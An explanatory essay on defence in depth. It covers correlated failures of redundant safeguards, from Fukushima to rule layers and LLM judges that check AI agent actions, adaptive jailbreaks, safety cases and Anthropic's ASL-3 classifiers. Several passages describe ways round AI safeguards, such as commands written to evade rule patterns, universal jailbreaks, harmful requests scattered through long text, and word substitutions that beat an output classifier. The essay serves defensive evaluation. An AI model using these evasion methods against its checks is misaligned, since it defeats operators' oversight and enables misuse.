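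When programs failed on the same input, the cause was often a different fault in each. Some of these faults were in unrelated parts of the programs and happened to affect the same inputs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that certain inputs are hard to handle and people get them wrong in different ways. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the job had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

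It is hard to confirm by testing that the layers in a stack fail independently when the claimed failure rates are low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such software needs. Safeguards with less ambitious claims have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a tester runs n representative cases and sees no joint miss, the usual statistical bound gives 95% confidence that the true joint miss rate is below about 3/n. Two layers that each miss 1% of harmful cases should together miss 0.01% if they are independent, so the tester needs about 30,000 harmful cases without a joint miss to support that figure directly.

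### Common causes and the beta factor

A single event can also disable several layers at once. A power cut may shut off both the alarm and the cameras, however different they are. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to include it in a calculation is the beta factor.

Take two emergency generators, each of which fails to start with probability Q. Suppose that a fraction β of these failures comes from causes that stop both generators, such as bad fuel from a shared tank, and that the rest are independent. Then

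P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the shared causes contribute 0.1% and the independent ones about 0.008%, for a total roughly eleven times the 0.01% that the product rule gives. A third generator on the same tank would nearly eliminate the independent part but leave the 0.1% unchanged, so the money would be better spent on a second tank.

The beta factor is crude because one number represents every shared cause. Engineers estimate it from records of past failures, or from how similar the components are and how close together they stand. The estimate applies only to the conditions the engineers considered, so a β based on years of ordinary starts is of little use for estimating the chance that a flood will disable several components at once.

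### Five levels and one wave

Nuclear engineers have thought about this longer than most. The scheme promoted by the International Atomic Energy Agency has five levels of defence:

1. Conservative design and careful operation prevent faults.
2. Control and monitoring systems detect faults and correct them before they become accidents.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control the accidents that the designers planned for.
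4. Additional equipment and procedures limit an accident that has gone beyond those plans.
5. Emergency services outside the plant protect the public from radiation that has escaped.

Each level is supposed to work when the one before it has failed. Whether it does depends largely on the design basis, the set of conditions and events that the plant must withstand. In the terms used earlier for a safeguard's claim, the design basis sets out the situations S and many of the assumptions E. If several levels rely on the same entry, an event outside the design basis can defeat them together.

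This happened at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. After a very large earthquake, the three running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling, as designed. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami reached the site. The operator had prepared the plant for a wave of around 6 metres, but the water rose to about 14 or 15 metres.

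The water wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away. It also flooded generators, electrical switchgear and some of the last-resort batteries in low-lying rooms. The operators lost most of their instruments and lighting, which made the measures for a severe accident much harder to carry out. They had to power gauges with salvaged car batteries and open valves by hand in the dark. The fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings. Outside the plant, the earthquake and tsunami had blocked roads and cut communications, which hampered the fifth level.

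The plant had more than a dozen diesel generators, and multiplying their individual failure rates would have made the loss of nearly all of them seem extremely unlikely. An air-cooled generator in a separate building on higher ground survived and kept two other reactors, which were already shut down, safe. Two more air-cooled generators stayed dry but were useless because the water had flooded the switchgear that connected them to the plant. Checking only whether the generators were different would have missed their dependence on switchgear that could flood.

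In 2008, calculations for the operator suggested that a large offshore earthquake could produce a tsunami of more than 15 metres at the site. The company asked for further study and had not strengthened its defences by 2011. It could therefore have corrected the error in the design basis, which would have protected the plant better than adding generators in the same basements.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

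An attacker can choose to strike when the generators are weakest, while the timing of a tsunami has nothing to do with their condition. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) asked how far lessons from reliability engineering apply to security. Diversity means making redundant safeguards different from each other. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is a valid tool for security too, and that some basic results about redundant systems carry over.

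Eckhardt and Lee's formula averages over the inputs that arrive, so it depends on how often each kind of input occurs. The weather and the pilot determine this for flight-control software, but an attacker can choose the inputs to a safeguard. That lets him move the joint miss rate away from the average and towards the rate for whichever case is most likely to pass every layer. Two layers are diverse enough against a well-informed attacker only if there are few or no cases that both are likely to miss. In the invented example, making different cases hard for each layer cut the attacker's success rate from 81% to 4.5%, a much bigger change than the drop in the average miss rate from 8.3% to 1.1%.

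Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity for Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, note that the possibility of malicious action adds design trade-offs to those safety engineers already know. For example, a spare copy of a database protects against a broken disk but gives a thief a second place to steal the data from.

### Rules and judges for AI agents

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can delete a database with a single command, so operators often check each action before it runs. One common check is a list of rules that flag dangerous patterns in the command's text. Another is a judge, a second language model that reads the proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

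Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how such checks fail together. The study used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a check should block them. It had one rule layer with 174 patterns and four judges, three of them Claude models and one GPT-5.5. Two of the pairs came out as follows:

| Pair | Misses alone | Product rule | Measured together | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
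|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |

When one of these two judges missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rule layer was the weakest of the three checks on its own, but pairing it with a judge worked far better than pairing the two judges.

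The last column is Yang's own measure. It converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is the n for which gⁿ equals the measured joint miss rate, or

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, g is 0.105, and 0.105 to the power 1.32 is about 0.052, so together they are equivalent to about one and a third independent layers. Every pair of judges in the study was equivalent to between about 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and every pair of the rule layer with a judge to between 1.8 and 2.1.

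Yang explains that when two layers have different miss rates, n is greater than 1 even if the weaker layer adds nothing. Suppose one layer misses 50% of cases and another misses 5%, all of which the weaker layer also misses. The joint miss rate is 5%, no better than the stronger layer alone, but n is 1.6. Yang therefore reports next to each result the minimum n, which is its value when the weaker layer adds nothing. For the rule layer and judge in the table, the minimum is 1.06, so their n of 2.06 reflects a real gain.

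Using judges from different companies made little difference. In a further test, a judge from DeepSeek missed many of the same cases as the others, and together with GPT-5.5 it was worth only about 1.3 layers. The judges may share habits from similar training, or some actions may be hard to recognise as dangerous. Yang tried to separate these explanations and found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how it was measured. Alotaibi and Ahmed faced a similar problem with seven safeguards against jailbreaks. When they adjusted for how easily the unprotected model produced each kind of harmful answer, the association between safeguards fell by 71%, excluding pairs that included their one dedicated guard model. Difficulty seems to explain a good deal of the overlap in both studies, but neither can establish how much the designs themselves have in common.

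Yang's results also show why an operator shouldn't choose a layer by its own miss rate. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed and one more layer would have caught. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 such cases and the fourth judge caught 22. Yang then enlarged the set of rules, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when added to the judges, the larger set caught the same 86 cases as before, because the judges already caught every action it newly blocked.

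These counts treat an action as missed if a check sends it to a person for review, whereas the table above treats it as caught. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, so its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The 9.8% figure is the relevant one when nobody is available to review.

#### An unfamiliar domain

The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the test set's three collections. Engineers had tuned the rules on one of these and patched them after failures on the other. In the third collection, which covered areas such as cloud accounts, databases and software deployment, the layer missed 52.9%. The rules had not been written for that kind of work, so they missed these actions even though nobody had tried to evade them.

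A layer like this may be independent of its partner and still let through half of what the partner misses. The operator needs layers that are both independent and effective in the setting where the stack will run. On a collection of dangerous commands from another research team, the rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The pairs of rules and judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence on those commands. Yang's figure of roughly two full layers therefore applies to the actions in the main study and may not hold elsewhere.

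Even there, Yang claims only to have found no sign that the rule layer and the judges fail together. There is too little data to establish independence, and two planned statistical tests for it failed. Yang also developed the rule system and the test collections, which makes the weaker result on the outside collection more informative. The layers can also change without notice. In 50 of 112 batches, one of the judges was a different model version from the one Yang had requested, and in most of these the difference was visible only in a log field.

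Yang excluded adaptive attackers from the study. An attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous command that matches none of them and include text meant to mislead the judge. Researchers have broken layered safeguards for language models by defeating one stage after another. The 1.3% in the table is an average over a fixed list of actions, so an operator who expects attackers to study the checks can't use it to estimate how often those attackers will succeed.

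### The case against layering

If layers gain so much less than the product rule suggests, the money may be better spent on one very good safeguard. OscarD (2025) argues for this in a forum post, *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* Budgets are limited, so every extra layer takes resources from the existing ones. An intelligent attacker can look for the weak spot in each layer, and a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. The post's example is a government's hackers facing ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs. A reader objected that safety engineers add barriers because even a good barrier is imperfect, not to excuse weak ones. OscarD agreed but replied that someone still has to decide how to divide the budget.

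The invented example from earlier shows how that decision depends on the threat. With one layer, the operator missed 13.5% of cases. Suppose that for the same price he can either add a second layer of the same kind or improve the first so that it misses 40% of hard cases instead of 90%. Against a random mix of cases, the two options perform almost equally: the second layer lowers the overall miss rate to 8.3%, and the improvement lowers it to 8.5%. Against an attacker who sends only hard cases, two layers miss 81% and the improved single layer misses 40%. Improving the first layer is then clearly the better purchase, unless the second layer is different enough to catch what the first can't.

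Every layer also blocks some legitimate use, and when any layer can refuse a request, the false alarms add up. In the example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a real stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, well above the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately. Their prompts included harmless counterparts to harmful requests, so ordinary users might meet fewer refusals. Still, users who are repeatedly blocked by a safeguard tend to look for ways round it.

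Extra parts also make a system harder to understand. Each one can interact with the others and may have its own weaknesses, which makes it harder to check an argument that the whole system is safe.

#### Complacency and hidden faults

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen worried that when a system has several defences, people can neglect one without consequence because the others still work. A maintenance team skips an inspection to save time, and another department runs a little short of staff. Each decision looks harmless to the people making it, and constant pressure to cut costs leads them to make more such decisions. The defences weaken together until an ordinary mistake is enough to cause an accident. The small bank whose customers all had the same PIN is a modest example, because careful handling of the letters kept the fault hidden for a long time.

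Complacency can begin at the design stage. Some supporters of having several programs vote on each result suggested that each program would need less testing because the others would outvote its errors. Knight and Leveson report a proposal to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists, which would be a serious mistake unless the programs failed independently.

This is probably the best argument against adding layers casually, but operators can address it by testing every layer with the others switched off, in an environment where a miss does no harm, and by recording which layer stopped each real case. If the last layer starts to catch things an earlier one used to, the earlier one has a problem, even though no harm has occurred yet. Without such records, a stack may look healthy when only one layer is still working.

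#### Delay and warning

The calculations so far cover a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, he has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and he will succeed eventually if nobody stops him.

A layer that raises an alarm changes this. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads the operator to shut the attacker out for good. The probability that he succeeds before that happens is

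s / (s + (1 − s)d).

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught. An attacker who keeps trying then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before he is caught. If the chance of catching him after each failure rises to 20%, his chance of success falls to about 5%. A layer that blocks very little can therefore be valuable because it detects failed attempts. Delay also helps, because it gives responders time to act on an alarm. Both benefits disappear if the attacker can return at once under another name, or if he can practise on his own copy of the safeguards, where his failures alert nobody.

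#### Flaws that nobody knows about

The main reason not to rely on one excellent safeguard is that people may be wrong about how good it is. Needham and Schroeder designed their protocol carefully, and it was later formally analysed, but seventeen years passed before Lowe published his attack on it.

Adding a mediocre second layer can reduce risk more than greatly improving an excellent safeguard. If a safeguard misses 0.1% of cases when its design is sound, but has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets everything through, its expected miss rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. Making the sound version ten times better lowers that only to about 5.0%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw. Adding a second layer that misses 10% of cases instead lowers it to about 0.5%, provided that the second layer's misses are unrelated to the flaw in the first.

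OscarD faces the same problem in considering how to show that a superintelligent AI is safe. He prefers one strong argument that people can check step by step to several vague ones, but admits that such arguments are hard to find and may contain an unnoticed mistake. Backups would help there too, although different methods of making an AI system safe may fail for the same reason. The calculation above assumes that the flaw doesn't affect the backup. If there is even a 20% chance that it does, the expected miss rate rises from about 0.5% to about 1.4%, and most of that 1.4% comes from the shared flaw.

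## What a test or a certificate says, and about which attackers

Any estimate of what a stack of safeguards can stop starts from miss rates measured against attacks that the testers chose. Researchers in machine-learning security have argued for years about which attacks to test, mostly for programs that recognise images. In 2013 some of them showed that altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice could change the program's answer. Researchers then proposed many defences, and others soon broke most of them.

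### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most of these defences addressed no real security problem. They describe an attacker by the error he wants to cause, what he knows about the system and what he can submit to it. He may need one specific error or be content with any. He may know the program's internals, or he may only be able to send it inputs and look at the answers. What he can submit varies a great deal:

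| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter, and his viewers don't mind odd cropping |
| Anything that looks normal to people nearby | A banned visitor in disguise walks past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
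| Anything that carries a certain content | A spammer's advertisement, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Well over fifty papers on defences used rules close to the top row, giving the attacker a random image and letting him change its pixels by a small total amount. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to accept that restriction and did not find one. The usual example was a vandal who puts subtle stickers on a stop sign to make self-driving cars misread it. But he doesn't need stickers, because he can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind can knock them down.

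A detector's success also depends on who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them, but if the defender commits first, the attacker can design inputs to evade the detector. Several published detectors worked only when the attacker committed first, which their designers had not made clear, and failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked.

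A year later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave advice on testing such defences. They wanted every designer to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because nobody can refute a security claim that leaves them out. An attack counts as breaking the defence only if it stays within those stated limits, though one that goes beyond them may still show that the defence has little practical use.

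Carlini and colleagues saw more use in the small-change rule than Gilmer's group did. They argued that a defence that can't withstand even small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, so the test helps rule out bad defences. They agreed that the rule matches real threats poorly and that a defence that passes the test may still fail against realistic attackers. They also said that a designer should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. The designer may keep something like a key secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

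These rules come from image recognition, but they also apply to language models. Someone who wants dangerous help from a model is in much the same position as the spammer. He can phrase his request however he likes as long as the answer is useful to him, so a test that allows only small changes to a fixed list of requests leaves out most of what he can do.

### Randomised smoothing, a guarantee with an exact edge

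Some defences for image classifiers come with a mathematical proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives one for a method that works with any classifier. The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

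Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The program's answer then stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. R is a Euclidean distance, so the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

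To see where the formula comes from, suppose that the classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog" and that 99% of the noisy copies of a picture come out as "cat". The attacker wants to push the picture in some direction until most copies come out as "dog". Cohen and colleagues proved that he needs the smallest push when all the "dog" copies lie in that direction, behind a flat boundary. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations out on one side, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the boundary is 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16 away. Until he has moved the picture that far, more than half of the copies still come out as "cat".

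In the form used earlier for a safeguard's claim, the set of attackers A includes people who know everything about the classifier and have unlimited computing power. However, they may only change the pixels, and by a total of less than 1.16.

#### Beyond the radius

A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Many ordinary changes are much larger. If a black-and-white picture has a sharp vertical edge 224 pixels high, moving the edge sideways by one pixel can turn 224 pixels from black to white. That is a distance of √224, or about 15, though a person would hardly notice the change. Rotating a picture slightly moves most of its edges, so the distance is usually far above 1.16 as well. Adding a black patch of ten by ten pixels to a white wall changes the picture by a distance of √100, or 10.

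The proof covers none of these changes, and Cohen and colleagues showed that it can't be extended to cover them using only pA and pB. For any change larger than R, some classifier with the same two probabilities would give a different answer, though not necessarily the classifier in use. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of the method that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, but those regions are bounded too.

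Even inside the radius, the guarantee is only that an attacker can't switch the program's answer to a different one, and the original answer may already be wrong. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the program with σ = 0.5 was right about 57% of the time with no attacker present, and it was both right and certified to a radius of 1.0 for only 37% of the pictures. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks meant to stop the program from answering. The program gives no answer when the vote among the noisy copies is close, and an attacker who stays just inside the radius can make this happen often, which is enough if he only wants to put the classifier out of action.

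Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs hold only for the particular images somebody has checked. This makes them weaker than proofs in cryptography, which don't have to be redone for every message.

### What a run without failures proves

Most safeguards around AI models have no proof behind them, only a record of attacks that failed. Suppose testers make n attempts on a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound of about 3/n, used earlier for layers that fail together, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

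(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

Randomised smoothing relies on the same calculation. Nobody can compute pA exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if every copy gets the same answer, they can only conclude that pA is above about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. The bound works well here because the program itself draws each noise sample independently from exactly the distribution used in the proof.

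People who test a safeguard against attacks don't have that advantage. Their sample is whatever attacks they thought of or collected, and p is the success rate for attacks drawn in the same way. If they took 300 attempts at random from last year's logs, the 1% applies to the kinds of attack users tried last year. The attempts also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten ideas may give little more evidence than ten attempts, and ten failed attempts only show that p is below about 26%.

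### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies the safeguards and adjusts his attack to them, so his attempts don't come from the distribution the testers sampled. Suppose that one in a thousand of the attacks people might try gets past a filter. Three hundred random attempts have a 74% chance of finding none of these, and the testers' 1% bound is then true. An attacker who tries one attack after another will need about a thousand attempts on average to find one that works, or fewer if he learns from his failures. If that attack works every time, his success rate from then on is close to 100%, and he can share the attack with other people. The testers' bound doesn't cover this repeated use, because it applies only to random attempts.

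Fixed tests also tend to make new safeguards look better than they are, because the attacks in them were developed against older safeguards. Many attacks on image classifiers calculate which tiny change to each pixel would most mislead the classifier. Some defences only made that calculation fail. This stopped the standard attacks, but images that could fool the classifier still existed, and researchers who knew about the defence found them by other means. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than originally reported.

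Testers can catch some of these mistakes themselves. If a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, something is wrong with the test, since the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one. Testers can also remove the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. If the attack still fails when the attacker can replace the whole image, the attack is faulty.

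The gap between fixed and adaptive tests can be just as large for language models. In *STACK* (2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that on one set of harmful requests the best conventional attack succeeded 0% of the time against a layered pipeline, while an attack designed for such pipelines succeeded 71% of the time. The researchers built this pipeline themselves and warn in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025) that it does not fully reproduce commercial systems, so the 71% is not an estimate for those. On the other hand, they let it refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most real services could tolerate.

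Stronger systems have also failed adaptive tests. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works across most questions in a field.

Safeguards can differ in usefulness even if all of them eventually fail, and the effort needed to defeat one is then more informative than whether it passed a test. AISI's first public report on trends in advanced AI, from December 2025, says its testers found some way past every system they tried. But finding a universal jailbreak, which used to take them minutes, now takes longer, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

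Passing even an adaptive test is evidence that a safeguard works, not proof. If six skilled people who know the design spend a month attacking a safeguard without success, that is good evidence that it will hold against attackers with similar skill, knowledge and time. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard will hold against a government agency that works on it for a year, or against thousands of hobbyists who share what they find.

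### Principles for testing safeguards against misuse

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the attackers and assumptions included.
2. List the safeguards that will be in place.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
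4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

The first step turns a rule for users ("Users may not use the model for cyberattacks") into a requirement for the developer ("The safeguards must prevent users from doing so"). The requirement is harder to satisfy, and the developer must also decide which users it covers.

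AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop someone with access to the model from getting harmful help, those that deny access in the first place, and those that keep the others effective over time. Its principles don't cover measures against theft of the model. Evidence about how well the safeguards work can come from red teams, who try to defeat them, from fixed sets of test cases, or from automated attacks. AISI wants third parties either to gather this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Safeguards must be reassessed because a new jailbreak may defeat one that was good enough at launch.

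AISI expected to update the principles, but its list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no new edition. A post of 12 October 2026 discusses the broader question of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need.

### The structure of a safety case

The last of the five steps requires an argument, and engineers in other industries have a standard form for one, called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition and describes two forms of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to help with the harm in question. Once the model is capable enough, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.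 According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have begun to explore documents of this kind.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out the second form for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. Several of them work at AISI. Their case starts from a single claim, that the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold T, and breaks it down into smaller claims until each has some evidence beneath it. Rearranged into the parts of a safeguard's claim, it looks like this:

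| Part of the claim | In the example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 | Experts judge, from tests of the model's abilities, that it adds serious risk only by helping such novices along one route to harm |
| Situation | Use of the developer's own service, in attempts that take more than two weeks | Experts judge that novices can't succeed faster |
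| Assumptions | The tests use realistic requests and safeguards, the model behaves as it does in real use, and the developer reacts to new attacks within a month | Expert judgement and the developer's written policies |
| Bound | Expected harm stays below T | Red-team results, combined with estimates of how long novices will persist |

#### Measuring effort

The red team in the example receives a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the route to harm. Its members try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes.

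Clymer and colleagues design the red team to be at least as dangerous as the novices. The developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards and pays them large sums when they succeed. They own no shares in the company, since shares might tempt them to go easy on it. They have at least the resources a novice would have, and may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets. The developer also avoids training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, apart from routine patches, because the safeguards might then work only against these testers.

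If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, the team would spend most of its time opening new ones. So the developer instead tells the team when it would have banned an account, and counts the time it would take to get another. A different red team measures that time.

#### From effort to risk

The resulting figures show how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. To find out whether this is enough to deter novices, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. Suppose a novice has r requests and could get Q of them answered per day from an unprotected assistant, so that he needs r/Q days. If the red team's results show that evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, he now needs r/Q + E(r). The model gives him the same chance of success as before, but at the later date:

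p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from each success, times the chance of success averaged over how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 novices start an attempt each year, and that each attempt takes 600 requests to an AI assistant at ten a day, or 60 days. Novices who finish have a 10% chance of success, and those who give up earlier have none. If the assistant has no safeguards, 20% of the novices finish, so one attempt a year succeeds on average (50 × 0.2 × 0.1). If evading the safeguards adds 100 days and only 2% are willing to work for 160 days, the average falls to 0.1 a year. Without any AI assistant, the work might take 200 days, which 1% would accept, and the average would be 0.05 a year. The assistant therefore adds 0.05 successes a year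 with safeguards and 0.95 without them.

The safeguards in this example only have to take more time to beat than most novices will spend. But if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 100 days shrink to almost nothing and the risk rises back towards the higher figure.

That is why the safety case includes a rule for what happens after launch. The red team keeps working, and if its results suggest that the risk will pass the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still need time to complete an attempt. A month's delay is acceptable in that case, but it would be far too long if a novice could cause the harm within days of getting the jailbreak.

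#### How much the example supports

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose cautious values. Too much caution is also a problem, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms burden companies needlessly.

Many branches of the argument end in expert judgement about whether the requests are representative, how many novices will try and how long they will persist. The final figure can change a great deal with the experts' answers. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak would not change how many people make an attempt. This looks particularly doubtful, because a jailbreak that spreads widely could easily attract some who would otherwise not have bothered. The case also assumes that models can't yet behave well in tests and differently in use without somebody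 noticing. That was a judgement about the models of 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new model.

Unlike an attack success rate alone, a safety case at least makes these judgements explicit, so critics can challenge them. If someone shows that novices can succeed in a week, readers can see which claim is false and that the one-month rule fails with it.

The method suits harms that take a novice many requests and several weeks. It is hard to apply when a few answers are enough, or when the routes to harm are too many for any set of requests to represent. It also depends on the claim that only novices matter. A developer worried about a well-funded group would need a stronger red team and new estimates of how long such a group would persist.

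## Safeguards against users who seek dangerous help

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an argument much like the imaginary safety case, but about a real product. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some of these safeguards protect the model's weights from theft. The others, called deployment measures, deal with people who use the model over the internet like any other customer. These people can type anything and read the answers, but they can't change the model or switch off the programs around it.

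Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 needed this much protection, but it could no longer rule that out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons.

### Whom the measures were meant to stop

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attackers as people or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to acquire and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The experts Anthropic consulted thought such projects require a lot of knowledge and skill, fail easily and often have a step where people get stuck. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) therefore assumes a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks or months.

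Since the model normally refuses, a user seeking dangerous help needs a jailbreak, and one that gets only one answer won't help much. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't make the answers much worse. It calls these "highly effective", and the deployment measures are mainly meant to keep them rare.

When Anthropic announced the measures, it said they were not aimed at harms unrelated to these four kinds of weapon, jailbreaks that aren't universal, or single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. The measures often block questions about such facts anyway, but Anthropic doesn't promise that they will. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

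Anthropic's policy requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and admitted that one could read it more strictly. It set no maximum miss rate because it saw no sound way to quantify the risk. The closest equivalent is a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

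That forecast is reassuring only if attackers need help for a long time. Someone with a two-month project would have such a jailbreak on at most 6 to 12 of his 60 days, but someone who needs only one afternoon of help could wait for a day when one is available. Anthropic says it has no confident view on how likely it is that an attacker needs so little help, since a novice might get a good plan in one session and carry it out alone.

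A trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. All of them still made critical errors.

### From the request to the repair

Suppose a user asks for help with one step of such a project. The oldest safeguard is the model's training to refuse. The model can connect the request with something the user wrote earlier in the conversation, but it can't check who he is or what he asked yesterday from another account. He can also keep rephrasing until he gets an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with no other protection.

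The input classifier is itself a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains it. The company writes a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into those that are prohibited, those that are clearly permitted, and those that may be acceptable but come close to the threat. A language model then generates example conversations of each kind, and the classifier learns from them. If the threat model changes, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples. But the input classifier must classify a request before the model answers. A user can scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text, which may get past the classifier even though the model can put the pieces together.

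The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. In the first design, the classifier received only the answer. If the user had told the model to replace the names of dangerous substances with harmless words, the answer looked harmless because the substitutions were defined only in the question.

Other classifiers review conversations afterward. They can be slower and more accurate because no customer is waiting, but they can't block an answer the user has already received, and they depend on how long Anthropic keeps the data. In May 2025 the company called this monitoring an important backstop. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the monitoring because the results were too hard to act on. Anyone who still counted it as a full layer of defence would have overestimated the protection.

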